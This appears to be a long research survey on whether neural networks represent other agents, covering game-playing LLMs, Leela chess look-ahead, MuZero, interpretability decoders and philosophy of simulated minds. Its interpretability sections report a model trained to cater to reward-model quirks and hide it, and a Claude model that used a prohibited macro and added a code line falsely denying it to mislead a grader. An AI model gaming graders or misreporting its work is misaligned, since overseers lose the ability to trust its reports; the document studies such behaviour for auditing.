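With the two types above, seeing A multiplies the odds of type 2 by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. An observer who started at even odds should now be 69% sure of type 2. The multiplier is the same no matter how many rounds have passed.

Sobotka and colleagues compared the changes in the probes' estimates with these ideal ones. Early in the matrix games, Llama's changes were about the right size. Later they were too small, and by round 10 their correlation with the ideal changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and The Chameleon, the correlation had fallen that far by the third turn. The models' stated estimates also got worse over time.

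This drift might reflect how the models store the evidence. If a model records the share of rounds in which the opponent played A, the first move determines that share completely, while the tenth can change it by at most a tenth. Estimates based on the share would then change less with each new move. The researchers also found that the first and latest moves were easier to read from Llama's activations than those in between, so Llama may not weigh all the rounds equally.

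### From an estimate to a move

To find out whether the models use their estimates, Sobotka and colleagues steered them toward a different estimate and checked whether their choices moved closer to those they made against an opponent who actually fit it. In the matrix games, this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20B at poker, steering did no better than chance. The estimates seem to have a small influence on the models' actions.

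The models also got lower payoffs than their estimates would have allowed. In about 95% of matrix games, the best action according to the probe's estimate had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. For Llama, acting on that estimate would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement.

The 95% figure sounds worse than it is because the models split their probability between A and B, so even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would count as falling short. The size of the shortfall is more informative, and it was large. Llama closed only 34% of the gap between random and perfect play.

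Much of this shortfall may have nothing to do with the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 points and A earns 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and B earns 7.9 and A earns 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A model's indecision in such a game isn't a failure to use information about the opponent, because that information doesn't change which action is better. Llama was also biased toward the letter A. It often chose A with more than 90% probability when A was the better action, but it was much less decisive when B was better.

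A fairer test of whether models use their estimates would include only games in which the best action depends on the opponent. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the probe's estimate into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably but their payoffs didn't consistently rise, so difficulty accessing the estimate isn't the only problem.

The newer GPT-5.4 mini does better. Acting on its stated estimate would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions and in 28.1% of games with three.

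A model can also play well without a readable estimate of its opponent's type. When the researchers described the two types only by their payoffs, the probes were least accurate, but Llama still chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. The researchers suggest that it may have chosen its action directly from the moves and payoffs, without representing the type at all.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports an even clearer case of information that had little effect on a model's choices. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on any layer could decode whether the opponent had been cooperating or defecting. This was easy because each opponent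 in the test prompts had made the same move every time. But the model favored defecting on all 100 prompts. Disabling the five attention heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed its probability of cooperating by only 4 percentage points, although backup heads may have hidden part of the effect.

Larger models cooperated with copies of themselves in every round, but this pattern disappeared when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the action names "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral ones. The models stopped cooperating when paired with Llama-3-8B, which defects. They therefore respond to what an opponent has done, but this requires only a record of the opponent's recent moves.

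## When a network plans ahead, does it represent what the other side will do?

A player can respond to an opponent's past moves using a record of them, but planning requires predicting the opponent's future moves. In some systems, these predictions can be read directly. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, for example, combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search program that builds a tree of possible continuations. Every second level of the tree consists of the opponent's moves. The same network suggests moves for both sides, so the search in effect models the opponent as another copy of Leela.

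MuZero learns games without being given their rules, so it plans with a learned world model. It turns the current position into a vector, called the hidden state, and predicts how each move will change that vector. The hidden states it predicts could contain information about what the opponent will do.

A network can also choose a move in a single forward pass, without a search tree or rollouts. If it takes the opponent's reply into account, it must do so in its activations. Researchers have studied this case most closely, using Leela's network without the search program.

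### Leela's next move but one

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of this network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. This transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations.

The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a much smaller network doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so Black's capture is the second move and the rook move is the third.

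If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its activations should already contain information about h4. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the first move. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. Copying the activations at the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55.

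One attention head often carries this information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 attention weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

They also trained a probe to predict the third move, given the first move's destination. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The third move wasn't obvious, since the smaller network gave it a probability of 10% or less even with the first two moves already on the board.

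*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles. The fifth move's destination also affected Leela's first move in most types of puzzle. Leela's look-ahead was near its limit at the seventh move, since patching that move's destination had only a small effect and a probe predicted the destination only slightly better than a probe on a random network did.

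Cruz also looked at puzzles in which Leela had two leading candidates for its first move. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, so the network seems to consider more than one plan. But Cruz kept only puzzles in which Leela assigned a probability of at least 70% to one reply to each first move, so the result doesn't show whether it considers several opponent replies to the same move.

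### Replies that a probe can read

Probes found the destinations of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice in any type of puzzle. The patching result covers only squares that the player's own moves don't use. In 83% of the puzzles used by Jenner and colleagues, the opponent's reply lands on the first move's destination, as Black's capture on g6 does, so patching can't separate the effects of the two moves. In the other 17%, patching the reply's destination had no notable effect.

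Leela may have this information without using it, but the experiment could also have missed its use. Jenner and colleagues suggest that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse. If both sides play their best, the value of a first move $m_1$ is

$$V(m_1) = \min_{m_2}\,\max_{m_3}\,V(m_1, m_2, m_3)$$

where $m_2$ is the opponent's reply and $m_3$ is the player's next move. Suppose the player can win one pawn after the best reply and five after the only other one. The first move is then worth one pawn. If the network loses track of the best reply, the value rises to five and the first move looks even better. If it loses track of the player's own best third move, the value can only fall or stay the same. Patching looked for a fall in the odds of the correct move, so it was well suited to finding the player's future moves and badly suited to finding the opponent's.

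A better test would use positions where a tempting first move fails because of a single reply by the opponent. If Leela uses information about that reply, disrupting that information should make Leela play the tempting move.

The altered positions may cause another problem. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that spoiled the first move but did not require the opponent's reply to change. If the opponent would reply the same way on both boards, the activations for that reply may be nearly identical, and copying them from one board to the other would have little or no effect.

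Jenner and colleagues also suggest that the replies may be too obvious to matter. They kept only puzzles in which the smaller network gave the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%. Leela might recognize the whole combination as a familiar pattern, without working out the reply separately. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and that patching may miss information spread across many parts of the network.

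Some of Cruz's other results suggest that the opponent's reply does matter. The third move's destination had the strongest effect when the opponent had just captured on the first move's square, and the weakest when the third move went to the square the opponent had just moved to. The same pattern appeared for the fifth move. But even before anyone moves, a position that calls for a sacrifice looks different from one that calls for a recapture, so Leela may be responding to the type of position rather than to a predicted reply.

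The fourth move was also harder to decode than the fifth, even though it comes sooner. Cruz suggests that the network represents the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The difference may also come from the puzzles. Each of the player's moves is the only winning one, while a losing opponent may have several equally bad replies. Jenner and colleagues removed puzzles with an unclear second move but not those with an unclear fourth, so even a perfect predictor might do worse on the fourth move than on the fifth.

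Even if Leela uses the reply, this would be a very limited model of an opponent. The version in these experiments takes only the current board as input, so it has no information about who is playing. The probes tested for the best reply, not the mistake a careless player might make. The destination of a move is one of 64 squares, or six bits of information.

### When look-ahead loses

Information about future moves can affect a network's choice without deciding it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the chess network Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In some puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the correct move but the final output didn't. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" for closer study.

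Leela's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and patching that move's destination still had an unusually large effect. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela's later layers increasingly favored safe moves. The training target doesn't explain this shift toward safe moves, because Leela learns to imitate the results of its own search program, which put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move in the forgotten puzzles.

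To test whether caution was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against several safety-related preferences. Steering it to give less priority to the opponent's threats worked best, recovering 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same steering but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

This is the best evidence here that something about the other side affects Leela's choice. But the researchers measured threats with a formula that scores the position on the board after a move, taken from an older chess program, Stockfish 8. A network could rate a position lower because an opposing queen attacks its rook, without predicting that the opponent will take the rook.

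### Must a capable agent have a model of others?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a model of its environment. This holds whatever kind of network the agent uses.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Suppose that, for every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices are then enough to calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

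$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. For example, another cook in a kitchen might pick up an onion 30% of the time when the agent puts one on the counter. The agent can press a red button and succeed if the cook picks up at most $k$ onions in 100 tries, or press a blue button and succeed if the cook picks up more than $k$. A perfect agent presses blue when $k$ is below 30 and red when it is 30 or more, so the value of $k$ where it switches reveals the probability. Counting each try as two steps and the button as one, these goals have 201 steps. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate can be off by at most about 0.05.

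The cook appears in this example only as a number, so an agent could pass the test by learning how often onions disappear, without representing what the cook wants or even that there is a cook. The theorem guarantees that a capable agent can predict how others affect its environment, but not that it represents them as agents. Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof doesn't show how an agent uses its world model. And because the method works from the agent's choices, it doesn't show where in the activations the world model is.

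Other agents also tend to break the theorem's assumptions. If another cook has a secret plan, the agent can't see everything that matters, and if that cook learns, the environment's rules change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that choose partly at random, but the environment's rules still have to stay fixed.

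### Looking inside learned world models

Nobody seems to have published a probe for other agents' goals or intentions inside a learned world model like MuZero's. The closest work looks at what such models predict will happen on the board or screen.

MuZero's calculation has two main steps:

$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t), \qquad (p_t, v_t) = f(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the hidden state and $a_t$ is a move. The function $g$ predicts the next hidden state, while $f$ gives the probabilities of the next moves, $p_t$, and an estimate of the outcome, $v_t$. In Go, the search program tries out both players' moves as $a_t$, and on the opponent's turn $p_t$ predicts the reply. In the video game Ms. Pacman, $a_t$ covers only the player's action, so $g$ has to predict what the ghosts will do.

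In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. For Go and Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game), the boards decoded from predicted states were accurate for a few moves but blurry after 20. They also decoded part of a Gomoku search tree, where both players' stones were clear in legal positions and blurry in impossible ones.

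MuZero's predictions in both games were worse on the second player's moves than on the first player's. MuZero learns by playing both sides, so this gap isn't evidence that it models opponents worse than it models itself.

Ms. Pacman would be a better place to look for a model of another agent, but the ghosts were blurry even before MuZero had predicted any future steps, so the blur can't come only from uncertainty about where they will go. Such uncertainty would be hard for MuZero to represent anyway because its world model is deterministic, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains. It predicts one next hidden state even if a ghost might turn either way.

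The decoder also differs from an ordinary probe because training it changed MuZero's own weights. The pictures show what a MuZero trained to reconstruct its screen can represent, and an ordinary MuZero may represent less.

Dreamer is another family of systems that learn by simulating the future in a world model. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, argues that such models usually treat teammates' behavior as undifferentiated noise. Leroy-Stone proposes splitting the hidden state into one part for the environment and another for the teammate, and training the second part to predict the teammate's next action, but reports no experiments. The environment part might still encode information about the teammate, because it has to reconstruct everything the agent sees, including the teammate.

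Models that generate video are sometimes called world models too. Interpretability researchers have started to study what these models represent about physics, as in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), but the evidence about how they handle people in a scene comes from the finished videos. In *MindWorldBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a picture and a description of what someone in it perceives, believes or wants, without saying what the person does next. For example, if a man believes an object is in a box that is actually empty, the video should show him opening that box. The models showed the right action in 11.9% to 59.5% of cases, with Google's Veo 3.1 scoring highest.

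The researchers describe an "Omniscient Bias", in which people in the videos act on the facts instead of their own beliefs. This can't be the main problem for Veo 3.1, which scored almost as low on prompts about desires (61.6%) as on prompts about beliefs (58.3%). Some videos also failed because they showed neither of the two relevant actions. A finished video can't show whether the model had no representation of the man's belief or had the right information but didn't act on it, like Leela with its forgotten puzzles.

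## Can a tool find a modeled agent that nobody told it to look for?

Researchers could train a probe to look for the man's belief inside a video model because they wrote the prompt and know what he believes. But a chat model might represent its user as grieving, or represent somebody who will later grade its answers, and a probe would reveal this only if a researcher had thought to look for it. Several methods are designed to need less guidance.

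### A search for knowledge that found Alice

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. Its purpose is to find what a model knows, even when researchers don't know the answers themselves. For each question, they make two texts that end in opposite answers and save the model's activations on both. They then train a probe to give the two texts probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by making this quantity as small as possible:

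$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalizes a probe for assigning 50% to everything. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be just as consistent. They then gave the language model Chinchilla-70B movie reviews, each followed by a randomly chosen statement that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative. A probe that outputs 1 for the text that agrees with Alice and 0 for the text that disagrees scores a perfect zero on the formula. The trained probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. Two other methods that use no labels gave the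 same result.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes, which seem to have found a modeled agent by accident, may only detect a repeated word. The two texts end with "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative", so one of them always repeats the word in Alice's opinion. When the researchers put "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of each prompt instead, the probes often found that word too.

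In a subtler version, Alice sorts texts by topic and always mislabels those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. She gives no opinion on the last text, so there is no word to repeat. When that text was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answer, while the other two methods mostly predicted the right topic. These probes may represent what Alice would say, or just the answer that the earlier examples lead the model to expect.

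A method that uses no labels finds whatever is most prominent in the activations, and a researcher still has to work out what it represents. Farquhar and colleagues could recognize the opinion of Alice, a character, because they had put her in the prompt.

### Thousands of features

A sparse autoencoder finds many features at once, so a less prominent one has a better chance of appearing. One common version turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, then tries to rebuild $h$ from the list:

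$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the difference between $\hat{h}$ and $h$, which requires no labels. The features are unnamed at first, so researchers collect the passages where a feature is most active and have a language model describe what the passages have in common. They can check the description by having another model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

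Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested whether these features help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. The investigator was an AI agent, and its target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier researchers had given the target information about its graders by training it on invented documents about 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training. They had then taught it to cater to 47 of these preferences, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

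A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't reliably help the investigator. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that graders reward them. In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder that had also been trained on the invented documents. This dependence on training data seriously limits the method's use for finding modeled agents, because most characters appear in only one story. A sparse autoencoder may well have features for jealousy and for job applications, but it is unlikely to have one for David's intention to get the job Linda wants.

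### Putting questions to the activations

LatentQA replaces the list of features with a second language model, called a decoder, that answers questions about the first model's activations. The decoder starts as a copy of the first model. Researchers insert the saved activations in place of a row of placeholder tokens, add a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and train the decoder to answer correctly.

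Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organization, used this method to study what Llama-3.1 models believe about their users. To get training examples with known answers, they wrote system prompts that reveal a trait, such as that the user exercises a few times a month. They followed each prompt with a user message for which the trait matters, such as a question about how many calories to eat, and kept the examples where the model's reply showed that it had used the trait. The decoder received activations only from the user's message, which doesn't mention exercise, so it couldn't succeed just by recovering the words of that message. But it could succeed if the model had carried forward a fact stated in the system prompt, which is easier than inferring one.

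The researchers wrote examples for 80 kinds of traits and held six back from training, including gender, age and religion. A probe can't detect a trait it wasn't trained on, but the decoder could often answer questions about these six, though a person still has to think of the question.

Choi and colleagues compared the decoder with simply asking the model. In real conversations, the decoder for the 8-billion-parameter Llama identified the user's gender 61% of the time, and asking the model worked 56% of the time. Neither figure is impressive, since always naming the more common gender would score about 50% or more unless many users were non-binary. The decoder had a larger lead on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, mainly because asking worked so badly. The decoder scored 47%, while asking scored 26% with an open question and 6% with multiple choice.

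The researchers compared the decoder's answers with the model's own belief about each user's gender, rather than the user's actual gender. To measure that belief, they had the smaller Llama write a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary for each user, and kept only the conversations where both gave the same gender. The decoder matched that gender 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' actual genders. However, the probe read only five tokens, while the decoder read the whole last message.

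### Sixteen concepts at a time

A LatentQA decoder gives an answer without showing what in the activations led to it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts a short list of concepts between the activations and the decoder. An encoder, which works much like the first half of a sparse autoencoder, selects 16 of 32,768 concepts for each token. The decoder receives only these concepts and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor its list to the answer.

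Most of the training needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three parts of 16 tokens each and ran Llama-3.1-8B on the first two. The decoder had to predict the third part using the concepts from the second. They then trained the decoder on questions about 78 user traits and tested it on two traits they had left out, gender and age. With enough web text, the decoder did about as well as LatentQA, so limiting it to 16 concepts per token only slightly reduced its performance. The decoder did poorly when they gave it the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder instead.

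However, the lists can be hard to interpret. In one example, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts had descriptions such as "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". A decoder can learn that such concepts are associated with men, but a person who read the list without a question in mind might never guess that it concerned the user's gender.

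The researchers also used the concepts to check surprising answers. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing safety, but when the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as supporting evidence, but such a concept was active almost every time, including when the decoder's answer didn't mention liability. A request for bomb-making instructions is also related to the law, whatever the assistant is worried about. If a decoder's answer said that a character in a story feared prison, the same check would show that prison was relevant, but not that the character was the one who feared it.

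### Descriptions without a question

Natural language autoencoders come closest to finding things that nobody asked about. They work like a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in place of the list of features. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs $z$. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error,

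$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got for three Claude models let the reconstructor account for 60 to 80% of the variation in activations. Translating a description into French or paraphrasing it made little difference, so the two models don't seem to be communicating in a hidden code.

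Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, when early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. Even before the word "vodka" appeared, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which the user's message had been translated into English but the reply had not.

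This is a good example of a tool finding something about a modeled agent that nobody had told it to look for. The researchers say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. In five conversations they checked, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. But counting mentions of Russian doesn't show whether the model believed the user was Russian or planned to answer in Russian, and training on the faulty data would have rewarded either.

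In another case, the modeled agent was a grader. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations characterized this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output mentioned no grader. The AI investigator also did better with these descriptions than with sparse autoencoder features. It could discover that the altered Haiku was exploiting its graders' supposed preferences even without access to any of the training data.

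### Who made the inference?

A verbalizer writes fluent text, but some of it is made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, for a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source the text didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such false claims were common and stayed about as common throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

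This makes it hard to judge how richly a network represents a character, because richness consists largely of details. Suppose a description of David's activations reads "guilty, rehearsing an excuse, hoping Linda doesn't call". These results suggest that the guilt is the most believable part and the excuse and the phone call are the least. The researchers could test only claims they could check against the text, and nobody can check that way whether the model represents David as hoping for anything.

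The verbalizer's initial training adds to the problem. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a passage. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating Claude's guesses.

Successful reconstruction doesn't rule out invention either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. If the verbalizer always described scenes of office rivalry as "a king suspects his minister", the reconstructor could learn to map that phrase to the office-rivalry activations and rebuild them well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev that fits this argument.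 Descriptions from a similar decoder identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Researchers have had some success in reducing false claims in descriptions of activations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a training method that slows the growth of false claims in three families of open models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced the number of false claims, and separately extended the autoencoders to use several layers and positions at once. But they found that training for too long can make the descriptions less useful for some kinds of audit.

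A decoder that never made a false claim could still mislead researchers about modeled agents, because it can make its own inferences. If the activations encode that Sally left the room before Anne moved the marble out of the basket, a decoder that can interpret stories can infer that Sally believes the marble is still there. Its answer would be correct about the story even if the model being studied had never represented her belief.

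*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this risk easier to see by using two models. One reconstructs the original text from an activation, and the other answers questions about the reconstruction. This approach recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest earlier method, and anyone can check the reconstruction for invented content. But if the reconstruction is the story of Sally and the marble, the second model is the one that works out what Sally believes.

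Direct questions make this worse because they suggest what to infer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained some question-answering decoders, and simple rewordings shifted their scores by about 10%. These decoders also gave confident but made-up answers. A verbalizer isn't given a question that could suggest an answer, which is one reason the researchers give more weight to its unprompted mention that a user is Russian.

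### Changing the activations and keeping the words

The model's mistakes can help distinguish its inferences from the decoder's. A decoder that inferred everything from the text should sometimes be right where the model is wrong. The decoder that Choi and colleagues trained matched the gender the model had assigned more often than the user's real one. This is encouraging, but the decoder began as a copy of the same model, so it may share the model's stereotypes and make the same mistakes independently.

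Choi and colleagues therefore changed the activations but not the words. They traced which neurons in Llama affect the country it assigns to a user, and found 14 for France. They then increased the activity of these neurons while the model read messages from users of other nationalities, such as one who wrote about needing kimchi stew to start the day. The model became more likely to write that the user was from France, and the decoder's answers tracked this change fairly closely, although it hadn't been trained on such edits. If the decoder had relied only on the mention of kimchi stew, it would have kept answering "South Korea". The edit might still have added France as a topic rather than as a fact about the user.

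They also ran the test in reverse, adjusting the activations until the decoder's output changed and then checking whether the model's behavior changed too. The behavior usually changed when the decoder used every layer. When the decoder used only a middle layer, its output changed but the model's behavior changed much less. The two decoders had identified traits about equally well, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a decoder uses the same information as the model. Editing one layer is also a weaker intervention than editing all of them, which may explain part of the difference.

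Researchers can make such an edit in words with a natural language autoencoder. In a toy experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The description had captured something the model used, though the setup was fragile and didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model. The same procedure could change "Linda trusts David" to "Linda suspects David" to test whether she still asks him for the reference.

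Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that auditors use the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then check these with other methods, as Anthropic did when it looked for the faulty training data. Some invention is acceptable in an audit because investigators can follow up false leads and discard them. But nobody has an independent way to check a vivid description of a character's inner life.

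Researchers could at least measure how much a decoder embellishes. Huang and colleagues took the activations for the message "Hi.", added a direction for one of 58 concepts, and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about anything specific. It named the concept far more often than a LatentQA decoder or the model itself did, and it could not have inferred the concept from the message. If researchers used the same method to add only a direction for an angry user, a good decoder should report the anger without giving a reason for it, because any reason would be invented.

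## What would make a modeled agent more than a description of someone?

Even if a decoder identified a character's anger perfectly, that would not settle whether anyone is angry. A classifier could sort a diary's pages into the writer's sad and happy days, even though the diary itself has no feelings.

A system can use information about a feeling without having that feeling. A diary doesn't use the information it contains, but a doctor uses information about a patient's pain to choose a dose of morphine, and the doctor doesn't hurt. The pain takes over the patient's attention and makes them want it to stop, while the doctor's information about it leads to a prescription. When a chat model apologizes to an angry user, it uses information about the anger much as the doctor does.

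Story characters are a harder case because the network has to produce what they do next. To write David's lukewarm reference, the network may need information about his ambition that affects his choices roughly as ambition affects a person's. A network that reproduces more of these effects resembles the doctor less.

A network can also write about feelings it couldn't have in the form it describes. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) quotes a GPT model as writing that the thought of public speaking made its heart race and its palms sweat. The model has no heart or palms, so at least those details describe someone else's anxiety.

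### From accurate models to people

Bostrom's example of an AI that simulates humans to study their psychology depends on the idea that a simulation could be somebody. Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), argues for this idea with a comparison to astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the movements of the planets with cycles and epicycles, which didn't much resemble the solar system. Later models used the laws of gravity to simulate a simplified Uranus and the other known planets from moment to moment, so accurately that astronomers could deduce the existence of Neptune from disturbances in Uranus's orbit. Yudkowsky suggests that the most accurate models of people may also be simplified but detailed simulations.

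People talk about their own experiences, so an accurate model of a person has to predict what that person would say about theirs. Yudkowsky writes that a very detailed model of him, if asked whether it was conscious, would answer that it seemed to be, "for much the same reason I do". If whatever makes Yudkowsky give that answer also makes him conscious, the model may be conscious too. It wouldn't have to be the same person as Yudkowsky, and Arbital adds that it wouldn't believe it was a model. Yudkowsky considers a conscious model likely, though not certain, when a sufficiently powerful mind models a human as accurately as it can and has no aversion to creating a sentient being inside itself.

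The argument depends on two disputable assumptions: that accurate prediction requires this much detail, and that a detailed enough simulation of a mind is a mind.

### Simulated storms and simulated games

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality, the property that makes a thought about something. He held that intentionality in humans and animals is a product of causal features of the brain. He thought that expecting real pain or understanding from a program was like expecting a computer simulation of a storm to get things wet, a mistake he called confusing "simulation with duplication".

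A simulated storm isn't a real storm, because a storm is made of wind and water. But when a chess program plays against a copy of itself, the game is real even though no wooden pieces move, because a game of chess is defined by its moves. Functionalists think minds are more like chess. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states, whatever the system is made of. The storm example doesn't show whether they are right about mental states such as pain.

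Searle thought that mental phenomena might depend on the physical and chemical properties of real brains. A common reply is to imagine replacing someone's neurons, one at a time, with devices that send the same signals. The person would behave as before and insist that nothing had changed, so it would be strange if their experience had faded. But this reply concerns a copy of an entire brain, and a language model's information about a modeled agent doesn't copy anyone's neurons. Someone could therefore accept the reply and still deny that the agent feels anything.

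A different physical objection comes from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. On this theory, the same program might be conscious on one machine and not on another. That would count against modeled agents being conscious, because they have no hardware of their own. The chips that compute Sally's belief also compute Anne's, and may be processing another user's request at the same time.

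If Searle or the integrated information theorists are right, no pattern in a network's activations could show that Carla is conscious. Interpretability can help answer the moral question only if functionalism, or something close to it, might be true.

### Could a summary predict just as well?

The most direct way to predict Fred with simulations is to run many versions of him. Arbital mentions particle filters, which are widely used to track things that can't be observed directly. A particle filter for Fred might start with 1,000 versions of him. If he smiles, it drops most of the versions that were about to frown and makes more copies of the rest. The probability that he will say $u$ is then

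$$P(u) = \sum_i P(F_i)\,P(u \mid F_i)$$

where each $F_i$ is one complete way that Fred could be.

Suppose we only want to know whether Fred will accept an invitation, and this depends only on his mood. There is a 50% chance that his mood is good, in which case he accepts 80% of the time. There is a 30% chance that it is neutral and he accepts half the time, and a 20% chance that it is bad and he accepts 10% of the time. The probability that he accepts is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.02, or 57%. This calculation has only three terms and doesn't contain a complete model of Fred.

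Yudkowsky replies that a model built from such shortcuts might still be sentient. This is reasonable for an enormous model made of many interacting summaries, but it gives us no reason to worry about the three-term sum.

Summaries work best in familiar situations. A rule that links Fred's mood to invitations won't predict what he would write after reading a book that changed his view of his marriage. To predict that, a system might have to work out how the book's ideas would interact with his memories and wishes. Current transformers apply a fixed number of layers to each token, which favors summaries, but a model that reasons in writing can use many more steps.

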